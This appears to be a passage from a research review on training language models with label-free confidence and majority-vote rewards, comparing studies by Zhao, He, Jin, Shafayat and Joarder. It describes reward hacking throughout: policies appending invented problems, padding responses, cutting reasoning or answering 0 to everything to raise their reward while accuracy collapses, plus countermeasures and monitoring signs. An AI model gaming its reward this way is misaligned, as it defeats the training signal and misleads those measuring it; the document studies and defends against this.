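When the researchers reused the settings from their smaller models, the failure appeared at the start of training. The 7B model already tended to begin a second problem before any updates, so the first groups sampled for GRPO could contain examples to reinforce. This strengthens the suspicion that the online run in the frozen-scorer experiment stayed stable only because its policy rarely began a second problem.

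Zhao and colleagues call the 7B failure a behavioural collapse and don't report how adding a second problem affected self-certainty. Exploitation is a likely explanation, since GRPO reinforces responses that score above the rest of their group, and the habit became more common. But random rewards had also damaged Qwen2.5-3B, so the 7B model could have drifted into the habit even if adding a second problem didn't raise the reward. Comparing the scores of responses with and without a second problem would show whether it did.

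To stabilise training, the researchers simplified the prompt, lowered the learning rate and sampled more responses per problem. Their table of settings also lists a smaller batch and a stronger KL penalty.

| | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B and 14B after the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Problems per update | 128 | 64 |
| Responses per problem | 7 | 14 (16 in the text) |
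| KL penalty β | 0.0005 (0.005 in the text) | 0.01 |
| Updates | 58 | 117 |
| Prompt | Reason first, box the answer, then stop | Give a step-by-step solution |

Both larger models then trained smoothly, still with an online scorer. Zhao and colleagues describe the new settings as a first, untuned trial. They changed so many settings at once that it is hard to tell which change mattered most.

The learning rate mattered. Elsewhere in the appendix, they report that a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ made the 7B model's performance fall after a short climb, and that 1 × 10⁻⁶ prevented this. The run with the short climb seems to be different from the one that failed immediately, and may already have used the simpler prompt.

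The extra responses may have helped too. On Qwen2.5-3B, using 14 responses per problem instead of 7 raised MATH500 accuracy from 0.612 to 0.644. The researchers attribute this gain to less noisy advantages.

Zhao and colleagues expected the prompt to have a strong influence because it is the only signal in Intuitor besides the reward and the problems. But unlike the 3B prompt, the new prompt didn't tell the model to stop after its answer, so it didn't work by forbidding the second problem.

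The changes may also have postponed the failure by slowing training down. Both runs made one pass through the data with the same type of learning-rate schedule. The peak learning rate times the number of updates is 117 × 10⁻⁶ for the new settings and 174 × 10⁻⁶ for the old ones, so the policy probably changed less under the new settings. A longer run would show whether the second problem eventually returned.

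Model size could be another factor. When He and colleagues trained models with majority voting, Qwen3-1.7B-Base stayed stable for much longer than Qwen3-4B-Base, and a 3B Llama model lasted longer than an 8B one. They suggest that larger models are more sensitive to errors in the reward. But their reward was different, and Intuitor's 14B run was stable with the new settings.

### Incomplete questions

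When a question has no proper answer, a policy can also drift into writing other problems instead of answering. Zhao and colleagues report that the incomplete questions that could make an Intuitor model repetitive could also make it more confident writing its own problem-like text than answering.

The averaging rule suggests why. If a question leaves out a number needed to solve it, a hesitant 200-token attempt might have an average self-certainty of 16, while a 200-token exercise that the model made up might average 22. The exercise earns a higher reward because self-certainty doesn't measure whether the text addresses the question. The policy could therefore replace its answer with a new problem, whereas in the frozen-scorer experiment it added one after its answer.

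The damage was usually temporary and limited to a small drop in benchmark scores. Failing to answer an unanswerable question does no harm, so the habit is harmful only if it carries over to answerable ones. The paper doesn't report how often this happened or how many of the training questions were incomplete.

### Two ways to raise an online score

With an online scorer, changing the policy's parameters affects both the text it writes and the score that text receives. If $u_\theta(y)$ is the score of response $y$ under the current policy $\pi_\theta$, the gradient of the expected score has two parts:

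$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[u_\theta(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[u_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta u_\theta(y)\big]$$

The first part makes high-scoring responses more likely, and the second makes the model more certain about whatever it has written. The second part is zero with a frozen scorer, because the scorer doesn't depend on the policy. Intuitor also leaves it out, since GRPO treats the scores as fixed numbers when it computes an update.

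Zhao and colleagues tracked the second part in the run where they raised self-certainty directly through its gradient. That run collapsed after an early gain in accuracy.

The effect of such an update can be worked out for a single prediction. The gradient of self-certainty with respect to the logit of token $j$ is

$$p(j) - \frac{1}{|V|}$$

so every token that is more likely than under a uniform distribution gets a push upwards, and every other token gets a push downwards. In the earlier four-token example, the model assigned probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. The gradients are +0.15, +0.05, −0.05 and −0.15. Adding them to the logits changes the probabilities to 0.44, 0.30, 0.18 and 0.08, and self-certainty rises from 0.122 to 0.177. The calculation doesn't even depend on which token the model sampled, let alone whether the answer was right.

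GRPO is less exposed to this problem because it uses only the score differences within a group, so the policy doesn't benefit from raising every score equally. For example, if the model becomes more certain of four responses and their scores rise from 17, 19, 21 and 23 to 22, 24, 26 and 28, their advantages don't change.

GRPO can still raise certainty indirectly by repeatedly reinforcing the most confident responses, as it did in the code experiment. Such a rise may remove the advantage of a trick like the appended problem, but this is conjecture.

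It is too strong to say that updating the scorer with the policy prevents reward exploitation in general. Training on self-certainty led Jin and colleagues' code model to cut its reasoning and lose accuracy.

### The sharpening theorem

He et al. give a mathematical argument for why updating a reward along with the policy can reinforce the policy's mistakes. They prove it for majority voting, which isn't a confidence reward because it doesn't use token probabilities, but its target also comes from the current policy.

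Let $p_k$ be the probability that the policy gives the majority answer after $k$ updates. If training fully optimised the reward at that point, with a KL penalty measured from the current policy, this probability would become

$$p_{k+1}^{*} = \frac{p_k\,e^{1/\beta}}{p_k\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p_k}$$

A full update would multiply the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. A real update moves only a fraction η of the way from $p_k$ to $p_{k+1}^{*}$, so $p_{k+1} = p_k + \eta\,(p_{k+1}^{*} - p_k)$.

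The theorem makes two assumptions: the majority answer stays the same throughout training, and each update makes at least some minimum amount of progress. The probability of the initial majority answer then converges to 1, whether or not that answer is correct. The remaining gap eventually shrinks by at least a constant factor per update. For example, with β = 1 and a starting probability of 0.4:

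| Update | Full steps (η = 1) | Small steps (η = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.644 | 0.424 |
| 2 | 0.831 | 0.449 |
| 3 | 0.931 | 0.473 |
| 4 | 0.973 | 0.496 |
| 5 | 0.990 | 0.520 |

With small steps, it takes ten updates to reach 0.627, but the end result is the same. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) separately reaches the same conclusion, that majority voting drives the probability of the model's top answer to 1 even if that answer is wrong.

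He and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on four MATH500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 responses per update. The majority answers started with probabilities between 6.6% and 15.1%. Within 50 updates, all four probabilities had risen to at least 98.5%, and none of the majority answers had changed.

With so many responses, chance has little influence on the vote, but each vote in their ordinary runs used only eight. If one answer has a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, the less likely answer wins such a vote about 17% of the time and ties another 23%. The majority answer can therefore change from one update to the next, contrary to the first assumption.

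The KL penalty in the theorem also differs from the usual one because the reference policy changes with each update. If the reference stayed fixed at the starting model, the optimum in this example would stay at 0.644 instead of rising towards 1. The difference matters little in the experiments because their penalties are weak. At β = 0.005, a fixed reference would also allow a probability of almost 1.

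The theorem doesn't by itself predict that accuracy will collapse. Suppose a model's responses are right 45% of the time on average, and its majority answer is right for 60% of the training problems. If the model came to give its original majority answer every time, accuracy on those problems would rise to 60% and stay there. This helps to explain the early gains from majority voting. For accuracy to fall far below its starting level, something else has to happen, such as the majority answers changing or training on some problems making the answers to others worse.

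The theorem doesn't cover self-certainty. He and colleagues sketch an extension to several other rewards, which requires that a more probable response always earn a higher reward. Self-certainty doesn't meet this condition, so they say it needs separate analysis, though they still expect it to sharpen the policy.

The condition also fails for mean log-probability, which the paper includes, because adding predictable filler lowers a response's total probability but raises its mean log-probability per token. The sketch works for sequence probability but doesn't account for the incentive to pad responses when the reward is averaged.

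### A collapse after about 1,000 updates

He and colleagues also looked for a limit in practice by combining the settings that had kept training most stable and running it for longer. Training still collapsed at around 1,000 updates, or roughly four passes through the data. They suggest that this reflects a fundamental limitation rather than a problem with the settings.

The long run probably used majority voting as its reward, since the surrounding experiment did, but the sentence reporting this result doesn't specify the reward. In the comparison of five rewards, which lasted about 250 updates, self-certainty declined slowly without collapsing. These experiments therefore don't show whether self-certainty with an online scorer would also have collapsed by update 1,000. The Intuitor runs were too short to show this, as the longest in that paper's table of settings had 117 updates.

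The limit is also not yet known to be general. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), which analyses when majority-vote rewards can replace answer checking, lists several reports of collapse but describes when label-free training works as an open question.

### When the moving target caused the failure

In experiments with majority voting, the fixed target was the more stable one, which complicates the comparison further. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority votes from its own current responses. They used RLOO, with 16 problems per update and 32 responses to each problem, and tested the model on three sets of competition problems not used in training.

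At first, the method worked about as well as training on correct answers, and at its peak it roughly doubled the starting model's accuracy. On the DAPO dataset, however, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then fell sharply, while training on correct answers kept improving the model. When accuracy fell, the agreement reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped. Training on MATH also collapsed when it continued for more than two passes through the data.

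After the collapse, the policy gave almost the same final answer to every problem, preceded by essentially random tokens. A confidence reward would normally penalise random text, but majority voting depends only on the final answer.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives a more readable example from Qwen2.5-3B, after 846 updates with majority voting on science questions. For a question about preparing a sucrose solution and another about the maximum speed of a wheel, the model's reasoning contained the correct result, but its final answer was 0. All its responses agreed on 0, so they received the full reward.

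Shafayat and colleagues then replaced the policy's changing majority votes with fixed labels. They sampled responses from the starting model, recorded the majority answer to each problem, and trained a new policy to match those answers. Training became much more stable, and performance was comparable to the original method's. They conclude that updating the labels may bring little benefit and can contribute to instability.

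This example uses invented numbers to show what storing the answers changes. Suppose the starting model's majority answer is correct for 60% of problems, the stored answer is 0 for 2% of problems, and the correct answer is 0 for 2% of problems.

| What the policy does on every problem | Reward from current votes | Reward from stored answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers 0 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
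| Gives the starting model's majority answer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Gives the correct answer | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

When the reward uses current votes, all three policies earn the maximum because each always agrees with itself. When it uses stored answers, a policy that answers 0 to every question earns almost nothing. But this reward still favours the starting model's mistakes over correct answers, which limits how much a policy can gain by matching the labels.

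A shared answer could spread because hard problems produce split votes. If 28 of 32 responses each give a different wrong answer and the other four give 0, then 0 wins the vote and training reinforces it. The policy may then give 0 more often on other hard problems, so that 0 wins more votes. This would fit Shafayat and colleagues' observation that the model collapsed sooner on DAPO than on the easier MATH problems. If the target answers are stored before training, the number of problems with 0 as the target can't grow.

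Shafayat and colleagues also trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 alone. For nearly every problem, the model again settled on a single answer, but accuracy stayed high, so the answers can't all have been the same. This is much closer to the sharpening theorem's outcome, in which each problem keeps its own majority answer. The researchers suggest that training stabilised once the model agreed with itself on every problem, because the reward then provided no further training signal. A large dataset keeps supplying problems on which the responses still disagree.

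### Frozen answers and frozen scorers

These results don't contradict Zhao and colleagues' experiment, because a stored answer and a frozen scorer constrain the policy differently. Each problem has its own stored answer, and a response earns the reward only by matching it, so appending a second problem gains nothing. A frozen confidence scorer doesn't check for a particular answer, so predictable text can raise the score on every problem.

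| | Moves with the policy | Fixed at the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | The policy can make its responses agree on one answer to everything | The policy can copy the starting model's mistakes |
| Confidence scorer | The policy can become more certain of its own text | The policy can search for text that the starting model finds predictable |

Training on frozen answers isn't always stable, however. In an extreme test of their theory, He and colleagues sampled eight responses to each of 1,024 problems and computed the majority votes once. They then made 1,024 updates using only those responses and rewards. The majority-voting reward reached 1.0, but accuracy on all three test sets fell to zero.

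This result is probably due more to the old responses than to the stored answers. Shafayat and colleagues fixed the labels but kept sampling new responses, whereas He and colleagues trained the policy on text from a model it had long since diverged from. Updating on one problem at a time was also risky in itself, since it led to collapse within 20 steps in their ordinary majority-voting runs.

Updating the scorer with the policy doesn't always lead to collapse. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compares ordinary majority voting with Co-rewarding-I on three Qwen models trained on MATH. He et al. describe a version of Co-rewarding-I that rewards agreement with the majority answers to both the original question and a rephrased one, so its targets still come from the current policy. Ordinary majority voting declined sharply on all three models, while the accuracy of the votes under Co-rewarding-I stayed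 stable. The rephrased questions may have made collapse harder to reach, but they didn't remove the incentive for it, since a policy that answered 0 to every question, original or rephrased, would still receive the full reward.

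## Countermeasures and warning signs

Updating the scorer along with the policy doesn't reliably prevent exploitation, so training on confidence needs other safeguards. Researchers have tried penalties, gentler training settings, smaller datasets and different rewards. Most of these delay collapse or block one exploit while leaving another open.

### The KL penalty

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with Intuitor at four strengths of the KL penalty.

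| β | MATH500 | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.598 | 0.809 | 0.081 | 0.390 |
| 0.0001 | 0.616 | 0.793 | 0.090 | 0.364 |
| 0.005 | 0.612 | 0.792 | 0.153 | 0.416 |
| 0.01 | 0.618 | 0.803 | 0.130 | 0.394 |

On MATH500, the best and worst settings differ by ten problems out of 500. On LiveCodeBench, the score at β = 0.005 is nearly double the score without a penalty. The untrained model scored 0.093 there, so training at the two weakest settings didn't improve its programming. The penalty seems to help with skills that the training problems don't exercise. This comparison can't show whether the penalty blocks an exploit, because even the run without one kept its accuracy in mathematics.

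A longer experiment suggests that a penalty of this size isn't enough. In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models on self-certainty as a baseline for their own method. They used an online scorer, β = 0.005 and the learning rate of Intuitor's smaller models, but ran the 1.5B and 3B models for 340 updates, nearly six passes through MATH. Accuracy peaked after 40 to 60 updates. On the 1.5B model, entropy fell from 2.4 to 0.08 by update 60, and responses shrank from about 990 tokens to templates of about 100. By the end, both models scored zero on GSM8K and at or near zero on MATH500.

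This is stronger evidence than the 7B failure that a policy can exploit self-certainty when the scorer is online. It also suggests why Intuitor's short runs looked stable. Both experiments used a cosine learning-rate schedule, so Intuitor's rate was close to zero by update 58. On a 340-update schedule, the rate would still be above 90% of its peak at that point.

Jin and colleagues also tested β = 0.005 on their code model. The table compares the runs by their final LiveCodeBench accuracy and response length.

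| Reward | Accuracy, no penalty | Tokens | Accuracy, β = 0.005 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 9.3% | 607 | 13.0% | 1,460 |
| Token entropy | 13.9% | about 8,100 | 12.7% | 1,038 |
| Mean log-probability | 13.9% | about 8,000 | 14.2% | 1,170 |
| Probability disparity | 13.3% | 8,180 | 14.1% | 1,170 |

They conclude that the penalty prevented padding under the last three rewards, although the model still lost most of its reasoning. But the self-certainty run with a penalty ended at step 80, while the one without it ended at step 200. If the other penalised runs were similarly short, they may have ended before padding began, since responses without a penalty were also about 1,000 tokens or shorter at step 100. On the 7B programming model, the penalty again slowed the fall in entropy but didn't improve final accuracy much.

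### Ending the score at the answer

Making the response end after its answer is a more direct defence against the appended problem. The prompt for Qwen2.5-3B included an instruction to stop right after the box. Zhao and colleagues didn't compare the prompt with and without this instruction. The instruction also doesn't change the reward, so a policy that doesn't follow it can still score higher.

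A stricter version would compute confidence only on the text up to the first final answer. In the earlier example, appending a problem to a 200-token answer raised its score from 20 to 23.6. With the cut-off, the score would stay at 20. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Jin and colleagues report testing this.

He et al. list a related design from RLSF (reinforcement learning from self-feedback), which averages probability disparity over only the tokens of the final answer. They left it out of their comparison of five rewards. Jin et al.'s version of probability disparity averages over the whole response.

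The cut-off would need two further rules. First, responses without a final answer would have to get the lowest reward, or the policy could avoid the cut-off by never boxing anything. Second, generation would have to end at the closing bracket of the box, because GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage and could still reinforce text after the answer whenever the answer scored well. For code, generation would stop at the end of the program, which would prevent padding after it.

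Even then, the policy could add filler before the answer, cut its reasoning, or solve an easier problem and box that result.

### Batch size, temperature and number of responses

Training settings affect how soon an exploit takes over, but they don't block any particular one. He and colleagues compared five rewards, and nearly every setting they tried eventually led to a decline. Mini-batch size and the number of responses made the most difference, but even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 updates.

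In the code experiment, Jin and colleagues compared 8, 12 and 16 responses per problem. With self-certainty as the reward, the 8-response run still averaged at least 3,000 tokens per response when it ended at step 80, while the 16-response run had fallen below 1,000 by step 90. Accuracy was 14.6% at the end of the 8-response run and 9.3% at step 200 of the 16-response run, but these figures aren't comparable because the runs stopped at such different points.

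Sampling more responses had improved Intuitor's accuracy on MATH500 in a short run. The two results are compatible because more responses make the advantages less noisy, which helps the policy follow the reward more closely. This is useful while correct answers still tend to earn higher confidence rewards, but harmful afterwards.

The number of passes over each batch of responses has a similar effect. When Jin and colleagues used three passes instead of one, the score under self-certainty training peaked at step 20 and fell to 9.2% by step 103. Under token entropy training, the score fell to 8.3% and responses were close to the token limit in length. But with a reward for passing test cases and a looser clipping rule, three passes gave the best result of all, 17.7%.

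They also varied the sampling temperature. The table gives peak and final accuracy on LiveCodeBench.

| Reward | Peak, 0.8 | Final, 0.8 | Peak, 1.2 | Final, 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 15.1% | 12.8% | 15.8% | 11.0% |
| Token entropy | 15.9% | 12.8% | 15.2% | 11.7% |
| Mean log-probability | 15.2% | 12.9% | 15.6% | 12.1% |
| Probability disparity | 15.6% | 13.4% | 15.6% | 11.8% |

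The higher temperature gave a lower final accuracy under every reward, yet the paper's introduction recommends high temperatures combined with early stopping. The peak accuracies offer little support for that advice, since they differ by less than one percentage point and the higher temperature gave the higher peak in only two of the four cases.

### Small datasets and test-time training

Another approach is to train on so few problems that the policy has little opportunity to change. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority voting on random subsets of DAPO-17k, ranging from 32 to 16,384 problems. Every run had 600 updates of 32 problems each. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, but subsets of 512 or more led to reward exploitation. They repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds, and with every seed the 32-problem run stayed stable and the 512-problem run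 collapsed.

One proposed explanation is that a small dataset teaches the model isolated answers without changing its general behaviour. After 600 updates, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. This fits the explanation but doesn't confirm it, because a collapse would itself increase the divergence.

The policy may also have largely stopped changing once its responses agreed on every problem, as in Shafayat and colleagues' run on 30 problems. With a confidence reward, the policy can keep changing after its responses agree, because token-based scores almost always differ slightly between responses. A small dataset may therefore offer less protection with this kind of reward.

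He and colleagues also chose 32 problems for which the starting model's majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 updates, none of the majority answers in training was right, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still improved. The model can't have learned correct answers from these rewards. The improvement may have come from sharpening on other problems, as they propose, or from more general changes such as better formatting.

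Their direct evidence for the first explanation is weaker than it looks. They trained the model on each of six problems it tended to get wrong, and two unseen problems went from wrong to right. But those were the same two that had gone from wrong to right when the model trained on them directly, so they were unusually easy to correct.

The practical use for small datasets is *test-time training*, in which the model trains on the questions it has to answer, without seeing the answers. He et al. trained a model this way with majority voting on the 40 problems of AMC 2023. Accuracy rose and then held steady, and accuracy on AIME 2024 also improved. In the run on the full DAPO-17k dataset, by contrast, accuracy rose and then fell.

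Confidence rewards did worse in the same role. Jin and colleagues trained their code model on the 279 problems of LiveCodeBench v5, using their four confidence rewards. Response length held up longer than in the main experiment but collapsed around step 70. Accuracy under self-certainty fell from 16% to 10%, while token entropy stayed near 14%. (The paper describes this as three passes through the data, but 136 updates with the default batch of 64 would be about 31 passes.)

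The two experiments don't contradict each other. He et al. found that training on 128 problems was safe and training on 512 was not, and Jin et al. used 279, which is between the two. The experiments also used different rewards and tasks. Training Jin et al.'s model on 40 programming problems would show whether confidence rewards have any safe training set size.

### Choosing a model by when it collapses

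He et al. used the collapse to judge which models are worth training with correct answers. Their *Model Collapse Step* is the update at which reward accuracy falls below 1% during training with majority voting. Reward accuracy is how often the voting reward matches the reward a correct answer key would give. Models that collapsed later gained more on AIME 2024 from ordinary training with correct answers. Across seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, the Model Collapse Step predicted this gain better than the usual measure based on repeated sampling.

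The test uses fewer tokens than full training because it can be shortened with settings that make models collapse sooner. With those settings, the seven models collapsed after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 updates. He et al. estimate that this took 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training all seven models on correct answers. However, the collapse times fall into two groups, so a strong correlation may reflect the gap between the groups more than the order within them.

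The test as He et al. define it requires correct answers, although they say it doesn't. Their definition uses reward accuracy, which compares the voting reward with the true reward. A version without labels would have to detect collapse from another sign, such as a sudden change in response length.

The test may not carry over from voting to confidence rewards either. In another of their experiments, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B kept its reward accuracy above 0.8 throughout majority-vote training on mathematics. When Jin and colleagues trained the same model on code with confidence rewards, it lost most of its reasoning within 100 updates. This suggests that a model that is stable under majority voting may be fragile under confidence rewards, though the switch to code may also have contributed to the loss.

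The results from He and colleagues are also evidence against using starting entropy to choose a model. Zhang and colleagues had proposed that confidence rewards help models with high starting entropy. But when He and colleagues compared base models with their fine-tuned versions in the Qwen and Llama families, the base models in both families started with higher entropy and collapsed sooner.

### Switching to checked answers

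Confidence training may still be useful as a first stage, before training with correct answers or test cases. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B for one pass through MATH with self-certainty as the reward, then for a second pass with correct answers. The model scored 0.672 on MATH500, compared with 0.644 after two passes with correct answers. On GSM8K the two methods scored almost the same, at 0.838 and 0.834. Averaging the advantages from the two rewards throughout a single run worked less well, scoring 0.632 on MATH500 compared with 0.636 for correct answers alone.

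The first stage may make the model's reasoning more coherent, so that GRPO can better identify what to reinforce afterwards. The 14-problem lead on MATH500 comes from one run and could be partly due to chance.

Jin and colleagues found no such advantage on code when they took checkpoints from confidence training and trained them for 40 more updates with test cases. Training with test cases from the start reached 15.4% on LiveCodeBench.

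| Confidence reward | Switch at step 50 | Switch at step 105 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 15.1% | 12.0% |
| Token entropy | 15.1% | 14.8% |
| Probability disparity | 14.6% | 14.2% |
| Mean log-probability | 14.3% | 13.9%, then 12.9% |

The main text's claim that GRPO couldn't repair the damage at late checkpoints holds for self-certainty, but the models trained on token entropy and probability disparity recovered almost completely. These models had started the second stage with entropy of only about 0.13, so low entropy alone doesn't make a model untrainable.

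In both studies, switching early did little harm. Zhao and colleagues switched after one pass of about 58 updates, close to Jin and colleagues' step-50 checkpoints. The benefit may have differed between the studies because Intuitor's base model had more to learn about the answer format.

Switching early could also reduce the need for test cases, because the second stage used them for only 40 updates. Measuring the reduction would require comparing the result with that of 40 updates of test-case training alone.

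### Combining confidence with agreement

Joarder and colleagues attribute the decline under both self-certainty and majority voting to rewards that favour whatever the model already finds likely. Their alternative combines the two rewards. The voting part gives each response a reward equal to the share of readable answers that match its own, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. The confidence part is self-certainty with an online scorer. They normalise each reward separately within the group, then add the results with equal weight. Without normalisation, self-certainty would dominate because its values are much larger.

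The earlier example of an appended problem shows how combining voting with confidence rewards can cancel the gain from padding. The three ordinary answers each scored 20 for self-certainty and the padded one scored 23.6, giving advantages of −0.58 and +1.73. Suppose the grader takes the last boxed answer in each response, so the padded response appears to give a different answer from the others. The voting rewards are then 0.75 for each ordinary answer and 0.25 for the padded one. After normalisation, these become +0.58 and −1.73, which exactly cancel the advantages from confidence.

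If the grader takes the answer from the first box instead, and all four answers match, the votes are equal and add nothing to the advantage. The padded response keeps an advantage of +0.87, half its original value, so GRPO still reinforces it. Agreement counteracts the confidence reward only when an exploit changes the answer the grader extracts.

The method therefore adds a third component, KL-Cov, aimed at the tokens that reduce entropy most. For each token $y_i$ with advantage $A_i$, it computes

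$$\left(\log p(y_i) - \overline{\log p}\right)\left(A_i - \overline{A}\right)$$

where the bars denote averages over the batch. The product is large when an already likely token belongs to a response with a high advantage, or an unlikely token to one with a low advantage. The 2% of tokens with the largest products receive an extra penalty for any change in their probability.

The table gives percent accuracy after 160 updates, and the share of each run's peak accuracy that remained after 340.

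| Model and method | GSM8K | MATH500 | GSM8K kept | MATH500 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, gold answers | 74.9 | 55.2 | 97.7% | 94.9% |
| 1.5B, self-certainty | 22.4 | 22.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1.5B, combined with KL-Cov | 68.3 | 51.6 | 88.9% | 92.0% |
| 3B, gold answers | 84.9 | 64.4 | 98.0% | 98.8% |
| 3B, self-certainty | 73.3 | 55.0 | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| 3B, combined with KL-Cov | 80.7 | 62.4 | 95.2% | 97.2% |

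The combined method also stayed stable for 240 updates on Qwen2.5-7B, where self-certainty alone fell to zero by update 100. This comparison somewhat favours the combined method, because the 7B baseline used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, which Zhao and colleagues had already found too high for this model.

Changing the rewards wasn't enough to prevent collapse. On the 1.5B model, training with voting alone collapsed between updates 120 and 140, and training with both rewards lasted until about update 250. With KL-Cov added, training was still stable when the run ended. This suggests reward structure is only part of the cause.

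It is also unclear what KL-Cov contributes. Joarder and colleagues tried penalty strengths from 0.0005 to 0.1, and all worked about equally well. They interpret this as robustness, but it is odd that a penalty 200 times weaker should have about the same effect. KL-Cov also removes GRPO's clipping rule for the selected tokens, which may matter more than the penalty. A run with neither clipping nor the penalty on those tokens would separate the effects of the two changes. Each result comes from a single run, as Joarder and colleagues acknowledge.

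### Rewards from self-verification

He et al. tried replacing the confidence reward with the model's judgement of whether its answer was right. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Solutions can be hard to find but take only simple arithmetic to check. After the model wrote a solution, it received a second prompt asking whether the solution was correct, and its response became the reward.

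The self-verification reward doesn't depend on how predictable the response is, so adding filler or omitting reasoning doesn't raise it directly. It can still be wrong, and the policy can learn to produce incorrect solutions that the model accepts. In training on 4,000 puzzles, reward accuracy dropped around step 200, which He and colleagues interpret as an attempt to exploit the verifier. It then recovered and stayed above 0.5, while the true success rate kept rising. Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base did better with self-verification as the reward than with mean log-probability.

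The outcome depended on how well the model followed instructions. Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned with only one of two verification prompts. The instruction-tuned version learned with both, and its accuracy rose from above 60% to above 80%.

He and colleagues classify self-verification as an external reward, but the score here still depends on the model's own verdict. Countdown is also a favourable test, since a few lines of code could check the arithmetic perfectly. For a long proof or an essay, checking may be as hard as writing, and the model could repeat the mistakes in its answer when it judges that answer.

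### What to monitor during training

None of these methods removes the need to watch for exploitation. The most useful signs are cheap to record, but each can mislead.

| Sign | What it can reveal | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Longer responses | Filler or an appended problem | Intuitor's 3B model wrote more while accuracy rose |
| Shorter responses | Lost reasoning | Test-case training also shortened responses by 27% |
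| Higher repetition ratio | Repetitive filler | An appended problem needn't repeat anything |
| Falling entropy | Growing confidence, right or wrong | The reward encourages this even when training works |
| Text after the final answer | An appended problem or padding | Changes before the answer don't show up |
| Reward rises while accuracy falls | Any exploit that costs accuracy | A small test set gives noisy estimates |

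In Intuitor's frozen-scorer run, response length jumped as accuracy collapsed, so it gave no early warning. Counting the tokens after the first boxed answer might have given one, because it could detect responses that continued past the answer while they were still rare. Repetition is worth measuring across responses as well as within them, since a policy might append the same exercise to its answers to many different problems.

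Entropy was an earlier warning sign in the code experiment. Under probability disparity, it had fallen by about a quarter at step 50, when switching to test cases still worked well, and by nearly 90% at step 105. Stopping at step 50 would have avoided the worst of the shortening, but that threshold was identified in hindsight and from only one model. When Joarder and colleagues trained on voting alone, however, entropy and response length both rose after the collapse.

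Only the last sign compares the reward with what it is meant to measure, and it needs the labels that confidence training was supposed to avoid. A few hundred labels may be enough, far fewer than the 7,500 in MATH. If a model solves 60% of 100 labelled problems, the standard error is about five percentage points, so a fall of that size at one checkpoint could easily be chance. With 500 problems, the standard error drops to about two points. In a field where nobody can supply a few hundred reliable answers, accuracy could fall unnoticed while the reward keeps rising.
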